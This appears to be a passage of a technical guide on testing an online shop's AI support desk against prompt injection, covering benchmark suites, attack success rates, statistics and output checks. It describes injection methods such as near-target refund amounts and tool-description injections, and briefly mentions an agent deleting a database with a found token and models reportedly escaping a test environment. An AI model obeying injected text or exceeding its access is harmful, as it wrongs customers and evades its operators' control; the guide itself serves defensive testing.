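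The last two rows could swap places. Only the courier can change its tool description, but the Amazon case shows that such a restriction can depend on a single token. The shop should repeat the seventh test whenever the description changes. If the shop later lets the agent open links in customers' emails, web pages will become a new entry point and belong near the top of the list, because anyone can write one.

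### Why the reports cannot give a frequency

Estimating how often injections disrupt software requires the number of disruptions and the number of tasks the software handled. Public reports cover only some of the disruptions and usually omit the number of tasks.

Incident reports also over-represent failures that outsiders can see. Cline's altered package was in a public registry, where the security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes after publication. The AI Incident Database entry on Cline draws on five public reports, two of them from Cline itself. No outside company monitors an online shop's refunds, and the shop has little reason to publish its mistakes. Its staff might not even consider a ticket sent to the wrong queue an incident.

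Garbled output is the most common goal of injections on the web, but none of the incidents above involved it. Such injections may rarely work, which would fit the low success rate in the summary test. They may also work unnoticed, or companies may notice the fault and fix it without disclosing it. The published evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, so the lack of reported cases is not a reason to skip testing for garbled output.

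The shop can learn more from its own records by counting the answers that the parser rejects and reading those cases to see whether outside text was responsible. The resulting count would be only a minimum, because the parser accepts wrong answers that are well formed.

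## Building the test and measuring disruption

The first item on the shop's list is an email that causes a wrong refund or reply. To test for this, the tester runs a copy of the support desk on ordinary emails, runs it again on the same emails with injected text added, and counts how many more tickets go wrong. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a few extra errors may be due to chance. Much of the work is separating the injection's effect from this variation.

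### Setting up the copy

The copy needs the live desk's prompt, model version, tool descriptions, parser, retry rules and queue, but none of its data or credentials. It should use made-up customers and orders that look plausible, because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, 2026).

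The tester replaces each tool that changes the outside world with a stub, which accepts the same calls and gives the same kinds of reply but only writes to a log. The refund stub, for example, records the order number and amount and returns a confirmation. Stubs also have to imitate failures. If the courier's stub never returns an error, the tester can't see whether an error would trigger a second refund.

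Stubs cover only the tools the tester knows about. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found on the machine, so the copy should hold no credentials that work elsewhere and have no network access except to the model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

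The test then goes like this:

1. The tester writes a set of ordinary emails and, for each one, the state in which the desk should end up, such as one ticket in the damaged-goods queue, one refund of 40 euros and one reply.
2. The tester restores the copy to its starting state, processes an email without injected text, and saves the trace and the final state.
3. The tester restores the copy again and processes the same email with injected text at one entry point, changing nothing else.
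4. Code compares both final states with the expected one.
5. The tester repeats this for the other emails, alternating clean and injected runs so that any change at the model's provider affects both.

Without the restoring, a note that the agent saved during an injected run could spoil the next clean one.

The injected text should come from an existing public test suite, so that other people can repeat the test and the shop doesn't have to write new attacks. It should appear only where the inventory shows that an outsider can write. It is also useful to run a control with harmless text of the same length, because length alone can cause failures, as it did in Khodayari and Acharya's summary test.

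The trace should contain the prompts, the model's raw output, the tool calls and their results, and all errors and retries. If it also includes token counts and times, the tester can calculate the amplification factor, which is the resources used with the injection divided by those used without it.

### Emulated tools, a sandbox or staged production

An emulated tool is a program that imitates a real one. In ToolEmu, an earlier test suite, a language model imitates the tools by making up their replies. This saves programming, but Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that an injection might also fool the model imitating the tool. Their own suite, also called AgentDojo, emulates tools with ordinary code that reads and changes stored data. These tools need few resources to run, are easy to reset and behave the same way every time, but they reproduce only the faults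 that their programmer thought of.

A test in a sandbox uses real software. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which adapts the suite to the UK government's Inspect testing framework, adds tasks in which the agent uses a terminal in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox. Real commands can fail in ways that emulated ones don't. For example, the agent that followed Windows junctions to the original files would probably have passed a test with emulated folders.

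Staged production is a second installation of the whole system, with test accounts at the payment provider and the courier. It can reveal faults that arise between components, such as the stalled queue. It is slower and costs more to run, and outside services may change between runs.

The shop could combine emulation with a staged system. It could emulate the refund, mail and courier tools for hundreds of runs while keeping its real parser, retry rules and queue. Then it could repeat the failures, and the cases with the worst outcomes, on the staged system.

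### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo has four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each contains made-up data and a set of tools. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases, with 240 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which the suite uses to place the injected text in data that the agent has to read to do the task.

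When the agent stops, one function checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both functions are ordinary code that examines the agent's answer and compares the stored data before and after the run, so the same records always produce the same result. AgentDojo also runs each injection task alone, as if a user had requested it, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't reach the goal even then, its failure to reach it during an attack isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

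Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no injection is present.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

They treat utility under attack as a form of robustness to denial of service, which makes it the closest of the three to a measure of disruption. They also tried texts meant only to make GPT-4o stop working, but none disrupted the agent more effectively than their standard text, which asks for a harmful action. A tester can therefore learn something about disruption from a suite designed to study hijacking. This is useful because only 2 of the 37 attack papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats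 in LLM Agents* target availability.

The measure is limited for the shop's purpose because it counts an agent that stops, one that pays the wrong amount and one that runs out of time as the same failure. The attack measure can also miss damage. One travel injection asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack scored 0%.

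### Results from 2024 to 2026

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that most of the models they tested in 2024 lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 27 points, while Command R+, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed by less than 2. Even without an injection, those last three models completed only 25 to 36% of the tasks, so they had less utility to lose.

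Later runs of AgentDojo give similar losses:

| Model | Source | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Loss in points | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024 | 69.0% | 50.1% | 18.9 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | Inspect Evals, own run, 2025 | 68.8% | 49.4% | 19.4 | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Inspect Evals, from the AgentDojo leaderboard, 2025 | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11.4 | 7.3% |
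| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Inspect Evals, own run, 2025 | 83.3% | 71.9% | 11.4 | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | *Kairos* (2026) | 82.7% | 59.8% | 22.9 | 47.0% |

GPT-4o's attack success rate differs by 16 percentage points between two runs of nominally the same attack. Inspect's version uses later tasks and its own code for running the agent, which may explain the gap. The loss in utility was nearly the same in both runs.

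These models are now old, and recent papers on newer ones mostly report attack success. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 banking cases, and neither carried out the attacker's goal. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan study in which 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models succeeded 0.5 to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Low rates on AgentDojo's standard text may overstate the progress, because that text has been public since 2024. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think that many newer models have probably trained on such templates.

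The entry point can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models, placing identical injected text either in a tool's output or in its description. Gemini-3-Flash followed the injection in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed. For most models the standard test, which places the text in the output, came close to the worse of the two rates, with a median shortfall of 1.4 points. But the shop can't know in advance whether its model is an exception, so it has to test the courier's tool description separately from the emails.

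### What newer suites add

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. In the others, an agent can look secure by sticking to its first plan and ignoring every instruction it reads. Their suite, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in which the agent has to replan, and each task includes a helpful instruction from a third party. An average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. AgentDyn also puts injected text where a stranger could plausibly write it, such as in an advertisement on a web page, while AgentDojo sometimes puts it in the page owner's text.

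Customers send instructions to support desks all the time. An email may ask the shop to use a new address or to send a replacement instead of a refund. The test set should include such emails, because otherwise a desk that ignores all instructions from customers could get a perfect score.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the material requires. The desk handles every email this way, so an average over AgentDojo's more precise tasks may understate how often attacks on it would succeed.

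AutoDojo also adapts the injected text to the defence being tested. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. A team that tests with fixed, public attack text should therefore treat a good result as a minimum requirement, and retest whenever it changes its defences.

Another recent suite, DTap, offers more than fifty simulated environments that copy widely used systems such as Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack. But no public suite will match the shop's own desk. The shop can take the injected text and scoring method from AgentDojo and write its own emails and state checks.

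### A model as judge

Code can check an amount or a queue, but whether a reply to a customer is polite and accurate is harder to check with code. Many testers leave this grading to another language model, which reads the trace. The trace of an injected run contains the injected text, so that model may follow it too, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues chose coded checks. Six of the 37 attack papers in the *Landscape* survey describe attacks that tamper with the scores of models that grade or review text.

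A judge model influenced by injected text does more harm than one that makes random mistakes, because it may grade clean runs correctly but pass injected runs that failed. The measured loss would then shrink or disappear. The International Network recommends checking a model's grades against human grades on a representative sample. For this test, the sample needs plenty of injected runs, and the tester should calculate the judge's error rate on them separately. It also helps to show the judge only the final reply and the facts that reply should contain, although the reply may repeat injected text. The shop doesn't need a judge for refunds and tickets.

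Coded checks can also be wrong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* fixed bugs in AgentDojo's tasks and removed some low-quality ones. *SecOPD* (2026) audited 46 mathematics answers that had been scored as new errors after a model was trained to resist injections. Twelve were correct, but the checker had rejected their form or failed to extract them. Before the full test, the shop should run a few emails and read the failed traces by hand.

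### How large is the loss?

Suppose the desk handles 180 of 200 clean emails correctly and 150 of 200 injected ones. The success rates are 90% and 75%, so the loss is 15 percentage points. Another 400 runs would give a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different it could reasonably be.

For a success rate p from n independent runs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This comes to 2.1 points for the clean runs and 3.1 for the injected ones. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points, in each direction, so it runs from roughly 8 to 22 points. The injection very probably does harm, but the shop can't tell whether it spoils about 8% of emails or about 22%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many runs.

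Small test sets can make injections appear to improve performance. In AgentDyn, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of its tasks without injections and 55.5% with them. This 2.2-point difference is too small to show that injections help, because the clean figure comes from 60 tasks and has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The tester can see this variation by running the clean emails twice.

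The calculation above treats all 400 runs as independent. The procedure at the start of this section produces pairs, because each email goes through the desk once with the injection and once without. An email that is hard for the desk will probably fail both times, and the tester can use this to get a more precise answer. The 200 pairs might divide like this:

| | Injected run succeeds | Injected run fails |
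|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 145 | 35 |
| Clean run fails | 5 | 15 |

The totals are still 180 and 150. Only the 40 emails with different outcomes provide evidence about the injection's effect. The injection spoiled 35 of them and coincided with an improvement in 5. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here it is 3.0 points, which narrows the interval to about 9 to 21 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis wherever two systems answer the same questions, since it requires nothing extra. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging several answers to each question can detect differences several times smaller.

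### Why repeated tasks count for less

Repeating the same email creates the opposite problem, an interval that is too narrow. Suppose the 200 clean runs were 20 emails processed 10 times each, and likewise for the injected runs. If each email produced the same result every time, the tester would have learned about only 20 emails. The first formula would then give an interval from about −8 to 38 points, which includes zero loss. Real repeats vary a little, so the true uncertainty lies between this extreme and the interval for independent runs.

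To correct for this, the tester averages each email's clean runs, averages its injected runs, and subtracts one average from the other, then calculates the standard error from the 20 differences. Miller shows that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which ignores the grouping.

AgentDojo has the same structure, because its 629 cases share 97 user tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report GPT-4o's benign utility as 69.0%, with a 95% margin of 3.6 points, which matches the margin for 629 independent runs. Counting each user task once would give a margin of about 9 points. Grouping by user task still doesn't account for all the overlap, since the security cases also share 27 injection tasks.

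The shop mainly wants to know how the desk handles customers' emails in general, so testing new emails is usually a better use of money than repeating the same 20, which shows how the desk handles those particular emails. NIST's *New Report* warns that benchmark results often conflate different notions of performance. In one of Miller's examples, getting two answers to each question instead of one removes a third of the variance, getting four removes half, and no number of answers removes more than two-thirds. Some repeats are still worthwhile because they reveal occasional faults.

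Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to reduce noise. The desk's customers will use the model at its original temperature, and it may behave differently at a lower one. The International Network notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for reasons on the provider's side.

### When nothing goes wrong

If 300 independent injected runs produce no failures, the failure rate may still be close to 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. When no run fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The two models with perfect records in *aiAuthZ* were tested on 20 cases each, so their true attack success rates could still be about 14%, and the paper warns that the sample is small.

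Even if each email has only a 1% chance of success, someone who sends 100 such emails has a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Good scores from a bad desk

Measuring the effect of an injection requires a clean baseline, run without any attack. Command R+ completed only 25.1% of its tasks under attack in 2024, but it completed 25.4% without an attack, so the injections barely changed its completion rate. The baseline also has to use the same settings as the runs it is compared with. In *SecOPD*, the newly trained models could read up to 32,768 tokens, while the original undefended model had a limit of 16,384. The shorter limit could cause failures unrelated to injection, though it may have made no difference. Tool names may also matter. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming tools in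 AgentDojo barely changed attack success but might have shifted benign utility.

The agent's own account of its work is poor evidence too. The desk may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the refund stub's log is empty. A test that searches the reply for a confirmation would count this as a success, so the test should check the log instead.

A low attack success rate can hide failed tasks, as it did for one defence in Chang and colleagues' simulated office. *CT0* (2026) compared AgentDojo agents with and without guards, which are filters meant to block attacks. One guard, which matched fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the guard. A model-based guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4, but it also cut the number of clean tasks (those without an attack) that the agent completed from 23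 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, only 2 attacks got through and the agent completed 22 of the clean tasks, so a guard doesn't have to disrupt this many tasks.

The contrast was even greater on AgentDyn's harder tasks, where adding the PIGuard filter lowered the GPT-4o agent's attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% but also lowered its benign utility from 53.3% to 10.0%. An agent can also avoid an attack by deferring actions. In one configuration tested in *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded, and the traces showed that the agent had often deferred payments whose details were unclear.

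The loss in points can mislead in the same way. In *Kairos*, a detector reduced GPT-4.1's loss from 22.9 points to 16.1, but it also lowered the agent's task completion from 82.7% to 40.1% without an injection and from 59.8% to 24.0% with one.

Papers don't always count utility under attack in the same way. In the Slack cases in *Kairos*, the undefended agent completed 60.0% of the user tasks and achieved 88.6% of the attacker's goals. These add up to 148.6%, so it did both in at least 48.6% of cases. AgentDojo's written definition counts a task as completed only if there are no adversarial side effects, so those cases should have counted as failures. Under the looser rule, which ignores side effects, a support ticket handled correctly but with an extra refund would pass.

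Retries hide faults by discarding failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds 75% of the time and the program allows three independent attempts, 98.4% of emails will eventually be handled successfully. That figure matters to customers, but it leaves out the time and money spent on failed attempts. An attempt that failed after the refund call may also have already paid the refund. The test should record the first attempt, the final result and every side effect along the way. Crashed and timed-out runs are also failures for the customer, so the test should count them as such.

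### What the test report must state

The International Network's guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves agents formally out of scope, but it says that many of its practices apply to them. It asks testers to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. A related post, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds the purpose of the test, its limitations and any conflicts of interest. For the support desk, a report that others can repeat would state:

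- the question the test was meant to answer, and who ran it and paid for it
- the model, provider, date, system prompt, temperature, context limit, tool names and tool descriptions
- which parts of the desk were real, emulated or stubbed, and how the tester restored the starting state
- the name and version of the public suite and attack, and the entry point that held the injected text
- the number of different emails, the number of injections, the repeats of each, and the pairing of clean and injected runs
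- the checks on the final state, including the treatment of a correct ticket with an unwanted side effect
- the raw counts behind benign utility, utility under attack and targeted attack success
- the confidence interval for the loss, the method of calculating it, and any grouping of repeated emails
- the number of retries, crashes, timeouts and excluded runs
- any use of a model as judge, with its error rate on clean and injected runs

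The suite's version matters because AgentDojo has grown from 629 to 949 security cases since 2024. The system prompt matters because Li and colleagues had to tell their agents to finish without asking for confirmation, and an agent that may ask a person could score differently. Published margins of error also need labels that say what they measure. Inspect Evals gives GPT-4o's benign utility as 68.8% plus or minus 4.8%, which appears to be one standard error, while Debenedetti and colleagues give 95% intervals, so the two margins aren't directly comparable.

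The public report should leave out the injected wording and give the suite's name and version, which are enough for another tester to find it. The shop can send the full traces privately to whoever has to fix the desk.

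## Testing for output that the next program cannot use or trust

In the example above, the desk mishandled 50 of 200 injected emails. To fix the desk, the shop needs to know what was wrong with the model's output each time and which program should have detected the problem.

The desk's model answers in JSON, a text format that gives each value a named field. A parser turns the text into data. A validator then compares the data with a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one must hold. The desk's schema requires a category, an order number and a refund amount. Four faults take different routes through these programs:

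| Fault | Parser | Validator | Database write | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output isn't valid JSON | Raises an error | Doesn't run | None | No ticket or reply |
| A required field is missing | Accepts the output | Rejects it | None, or a ticket with a gap if there is no validator | No ticket, or a reply without a refund |
| A value has the right form but is false | Accepts the output | Accepts it | The false value | A wrong refund and a normal confirmation |
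| The output is empty or stops early | Usually raises an error | Usually doesn't run | Usually none | No ticket or reply |

A lenient parser can turn the other faults into false values. If the output stops after the 4 in "40", a parser that repairs unfinished JSON by adding the closing bracket could record a refund of 4 euros. Verma (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026) scored the same 1,319 answers to mathematics problems with three rules for finding the final number, and measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The test should therefore use the desk's real parser.

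### What a schema guarantees

Many providers offer constrained generation, which enforces a schema while the model writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes how the software then sets the probability of every token the schema doesn't allow to zero and divides the probability of each allowed token by the allowed tokens' total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

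The desk's model can then write only a number after the refund field's name, but the number can still be wrong, because the schema doesn't contain the order's price. The wording of a field's name can also influence the value, because the model writes the name first.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured the difference between valid and correct output. Five small models did 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. The two Llama models each produced valid output on 11 tasks without it, and all five models produced valid output on all 14 with it. The constraints also fixed some values, such as prices that a model had written as text.

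Other mistakes remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints. The schema accepted this because it required only one call. Another model requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email was just the numbers 1 to 5. None of these tasks contained an injection, and the largest model made almost no mistakes. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that a rigid schema can itself harm small models' performance by leaving them no room to work out an answer.

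The providers don't promise correct values either. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to validate the values in their own code. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that the model may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI also makes developers mark every field as required, so the model has to enter something even if a customer forgot the order number. The schema can allow "null" for this case, and the tester should send an email without an order number to check that the model enters "null".

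Providers handle limits on values differently. Suppose the shop's schema caps refunds at 100 euros. OpenAI supports such a cap, except on fine-tuned models. Google supports it too, but its models ignore any schema property outside the supported set. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's service rejects a schema that contains a maximum. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries move the cap into the field's description instead, and some then check the answer. One TypeScript helper skips that check, so a refund of 400 euros would pass. The shop should enforce the cap in its own code, so that changing providers can't remove it.

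Even when given a list of permitted values, Anthropic's models may return one with different capitalisation, which could send a ticket to a queue that doesn't exist. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that constrained modes could lower the share of valid output on large, deeply nested schemas, though the desk's three fields are far simpler.

### Empty and unfinished answers

A provider can report success for an answer that the desk can't use. When an Anthropic model refuses a request, the response has status code 200, the usual success code, and its text may not fit the schema. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that every successful response includes a stop reason, which shows whether the model finished normally, refused, reached a token limit or filled its context window. The desk should check this field before it parses the answer.

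Token limits can have a large effect on accuracy. Verma gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of the answer. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. With 256 tokens, the model reached the limit on 59.2% of the problems. When Verma let the model write out its reasoning first, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for an answer.

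An injection that sends the model on a long detour could therefore leave the desk with an empty answer. The tester should compare how often clean and injected runs reach the limit. Constrained generation doesn't prevent this fault. In 2024, Willison quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that confused models can keep printing valid text without closing the JSON object until they hit the token limit.

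### Faults that the code hides

The parser's error helps only if the surrounding code reports it. Many programs replace a missing value with a default, such as zero or an empty string. Others catch the error and continue without recording it.

Anthropic's documentation contains examples of both patterns. One Go sample ignores the error that the JSON decoder returns. In Go, fields that the decoder never fills keep their starting values, so a support desk built this way could continue with an empty category and a refund of zero. It might then tell the customer that no refund was due. The PHP sample does nothing when parsing fails, so at the support desk the email would disappear. These samples are short demonstrations, not finished software, but developers often copy them.

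*FailureAtlas* (2026), a small catalogue of faults in the systems that serve models, argues that the most dangerous faults corrupt a system's data while its health checks report no problem. The catalogue has only two such entries, so it can't show how common such faults are. Vinay describes a similar silent failure, in which output has valid syntax but breaks a business rule.

To find hidden faults, the tester can replace the model with a stub that returns saved outputs: an empty string, an object cut off halfway, an object without an amount, and a refusal marked as a success. This requires no injection, and the result is the same every time, so one run of each is enough. For each output, the tester checks that the log contains an error and that the email reaches a person. The desk should also store "no amount given" differently from zero, so that a missing amount isn't treated as a decision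 to refund nothing.

### Injections that ask for almost the right answer

Most attack suites use injections with a goal unrelated to the task, such as changing a password. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTBench, a benchmark of "near-target" injections, whose intended result is close to the correct one. In one banking task, the correct action is to schedule a regular payment of 50. The near-target version has the same recipient and date, but the amount is 51.

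The benchmark uses 1,399 language tasks from ten datasets, including question answering, summarization and code completion, and adds agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Gong and colleagues derived the targets from correct answers and sorted them into two overlapping groups, incorrect results and results that do concrete harm. Every targeted tool call had to fit the tool's schema, so a schema check would accept all of them.

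Each of seven models faced three near-target injections of each kind per task, and three ordinary ones with fixed goals for comparison. The injections were the same for every model. A task counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of the three attempts produced the intended change and the same change hadn't appeared without an injection. A language model judged the text answers, while code compared near-target tool calls and their key arguments with the target. These are the attacker's success rates:

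| Model | Language tasks: ordinary | Language tasks: incorrect | Language tasks: harmful | AgentDojo: ordinary | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
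| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

Most of these models would have looked safe in ordinary tests. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign to resist prompt injection, but it gave an incorrect result on more than a third of the language tasks. On code completion, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every ordinary injection but produced the incorrect target in 56.6% of tasks. On the language tasks, one attempt to make a model produce an incorrect target succeeded more often than three ordinary attempts, and this was true for every model.

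The rates are approximate. Human reviewers confirmed that 91.3% of a sample of the incorrect language targets were wrong, so a few attacks counted as successes may have produced acceptable answers. The reviewers agreed with the judge model on 91 to 93% of the records they checked. The comparison between near-target and ordinary attacks on AgentDojo is less reliable, because a near-target attack succeeded as soon as the model requested the wrong call, while an ordinary attack had to pass AgentDojo's own check of the result. The model that wrote the injections also saw the correct answer, whereas someone who emails the shop wouldn't see the correct tool call, although a customer would know what the order cost.

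Some models may have treated the injected sentence as a correction to the document rather than a command. This makes little difference to the shop, since the refund is wrong either way. Its test set should include near-target cases. Comparing each refund with the exact amount in the expected state would reveal even an extra euro.

### Checks for the support desk

The desk needs checks that don't depend on the model noticing a problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a related problem that involved no attacker, in which an outside service returned faulty data without an error message. Three frontier models reported a wrong count in 59.0 to 89.4% of the runs. When the researchers told the models to check the count themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on fault-free runs dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because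 the models mostly refused to answer. A check in ordinary code left at most 1.4% of the answers wrong and kept accuracy on fault-free runs at 98.1%. The desk can likewise either ask the model to be careful or compare the values in code.

For the support desk, the tests could assert the following:

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Complete answer | The stop reason shows a normal ending |
| Valid syntax | The whole output parses as one object, with the three required fields, the right types and nothing else |
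| Permitted range | The category is on the shop's list, ignoring capitalisation, and the refund is between 0 and 100 euros |
| Agreement with the order database | The order exists and belongs to the sender, and the refund is no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refund |
| Defined result after a failure | The desk pays nothing, opens one ticket for a person with the email and the reason, and moves on to the next email |

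If the desk retries the model before handing the email to a person, it needs to limit the number of retries. It also needs to check who owns the order, because the order number comes from the model too, and an injection could name another customer's order with a price that matches the refund. The desk should take the sender's address from the mail server, not from the model's output.

Each check needs at least one test case that fails only that check. Otherwise, an earlier check may hide that a later one doesn't work. The clean emails then show how many good answers the checks reject. Chavan found that exact comparison produced 10 false failures over details such as the final period in "TechCorp Inc." and fixed this by ignoring case, spaces and punctuation. The shop could do the same for names but not for amounts, because without the period 40.00 becomes 4000.

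### A wrong refund in the right format

Suppose a customer emails to report a broken lamp from order 1182. The lamp cost 40 euros and was the only item in the order. The email contains an injection, and the model returns "damaged goods", order 1182 and a refund of 46 euros.

| Check | What the desk finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | The model stopped normally | Pass |
| Valid syntax | All three fields are present and have the right types | Pass |
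| Permitted range | The category is on the list, and 46 is between 0 and 100 | Pass |
| Agreement with the order database | The sender placed the order but paid only 40 euros | Fail |

The desk pays nothing and opens a ticket for a person. If it had checked only the schema, it would have paid 6 euros too much and confirmed the refund in a normal reply.

The agreement check can also miss a wrong refund. If the order had included a 6-euro light bulb as well, the customer would have paid 46 euros, and the wrong refund would have passed. The shop can prevent this by having the model name the damaged item and letting code look up the price. The model might still name the wrong item or category, and the order database can't show what broke, so someone at the shop has to compare a sample of tickets with the original emails to catch those errors.

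## Testing for wrong, missing and repeated tool calls

The checks above test one answer at a time, but an agent at the support desk may look up an order, ask the courier about a parcel, pay a refund, open a ticket and write a reply. Each call can look fine by itself even when the agent mishandles the request as a whole. For example, an email that confirms a refund is a well-formed call even if the agent never called the refund tool.

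### Where a call can go wrong

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, divide a tool call into stages. The model chooses a tool, works out what its schema requires, fills in the arguments and interprets what comes back. An agent that makes several calls can also make them in the wrong order, leave one out or repeat one. At the desk, the faults might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Can code stop it before the call runs? | What the final state shows |
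|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent pays a refund when the customer only asked where a parcel was | Yes, with a list of permitted tools | A refund nobody requested |
| Wrong argument | The refund names another customer's order | Often, by checking the order database | Money in the wrong account |
| Wrong order | The agent confirms a refund before the refund tool has answered | Yes, by requiring the earlier result | Perhaps nothing, if the refund then succeeds |
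| Missing call | The agent never calls the refund tool | No, because there is no call to stop | No refund |
| Repeated call | The agent pays again after an error message | Yes, with a record of earlier attempts | Two refunds |
| Misread result | The courier reports a delivery, but the agent tells the customer that the parcel is lost | Only if code compares the reply with the result | A false reply |

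Code can catch a missing call only when the agent tries to finish. Calls in the wrong order may produce the same final state as calls in the right order, so the tester also needs the trace.

The error a tester sees may result from an earlier one. If the model picks the wrong tool, its arguments will usually be wrong too, and a log that records only "wrong argument" will lead the tester to the wrong repair. Zheng and colleagues traced failures back to the earliest faulty stage and estimated that correcting that stage alone would have fixed 71 of 98 failed cases. They also tested two repairs on GPT-5.4 mini, each on 30 tasks. Adding the familiar tool names raised successes from 21 to 30 on tasks where altered names had caused errors. Telling the model to reason carefully about arguments left successes at 21 on tasks where the wording of the request had led it to the wrong tool.

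### The 2024 experiments on induced failure

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested injections meant to make agents malfunction rather than steal or destroy anything. One kind was an instruction to keep repeating an action, and the other was an instruction to take a harmless action unrelated to the task. The main experiment used 144 cases with more than 300 tools, which were emulated as in ToolEmu.

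With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent's model, 15.3% of the tasks failed without an attack. The failure rate rose to 59.4% with the repetition text and 26.4% with the wrong-function text. The researchers then tried the repetition text on two other models:

| Model | Failures without an attack | Failures with the repetition text | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% | 44.1 |
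| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% | 23.0 |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% | 77.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models resist attacks better, and the results for the two OpenAI models fit that conclusion. But Claude 2 failed less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo on clean tasks and far more often under attack, so good performance on clean tasks didn't predict resistance.

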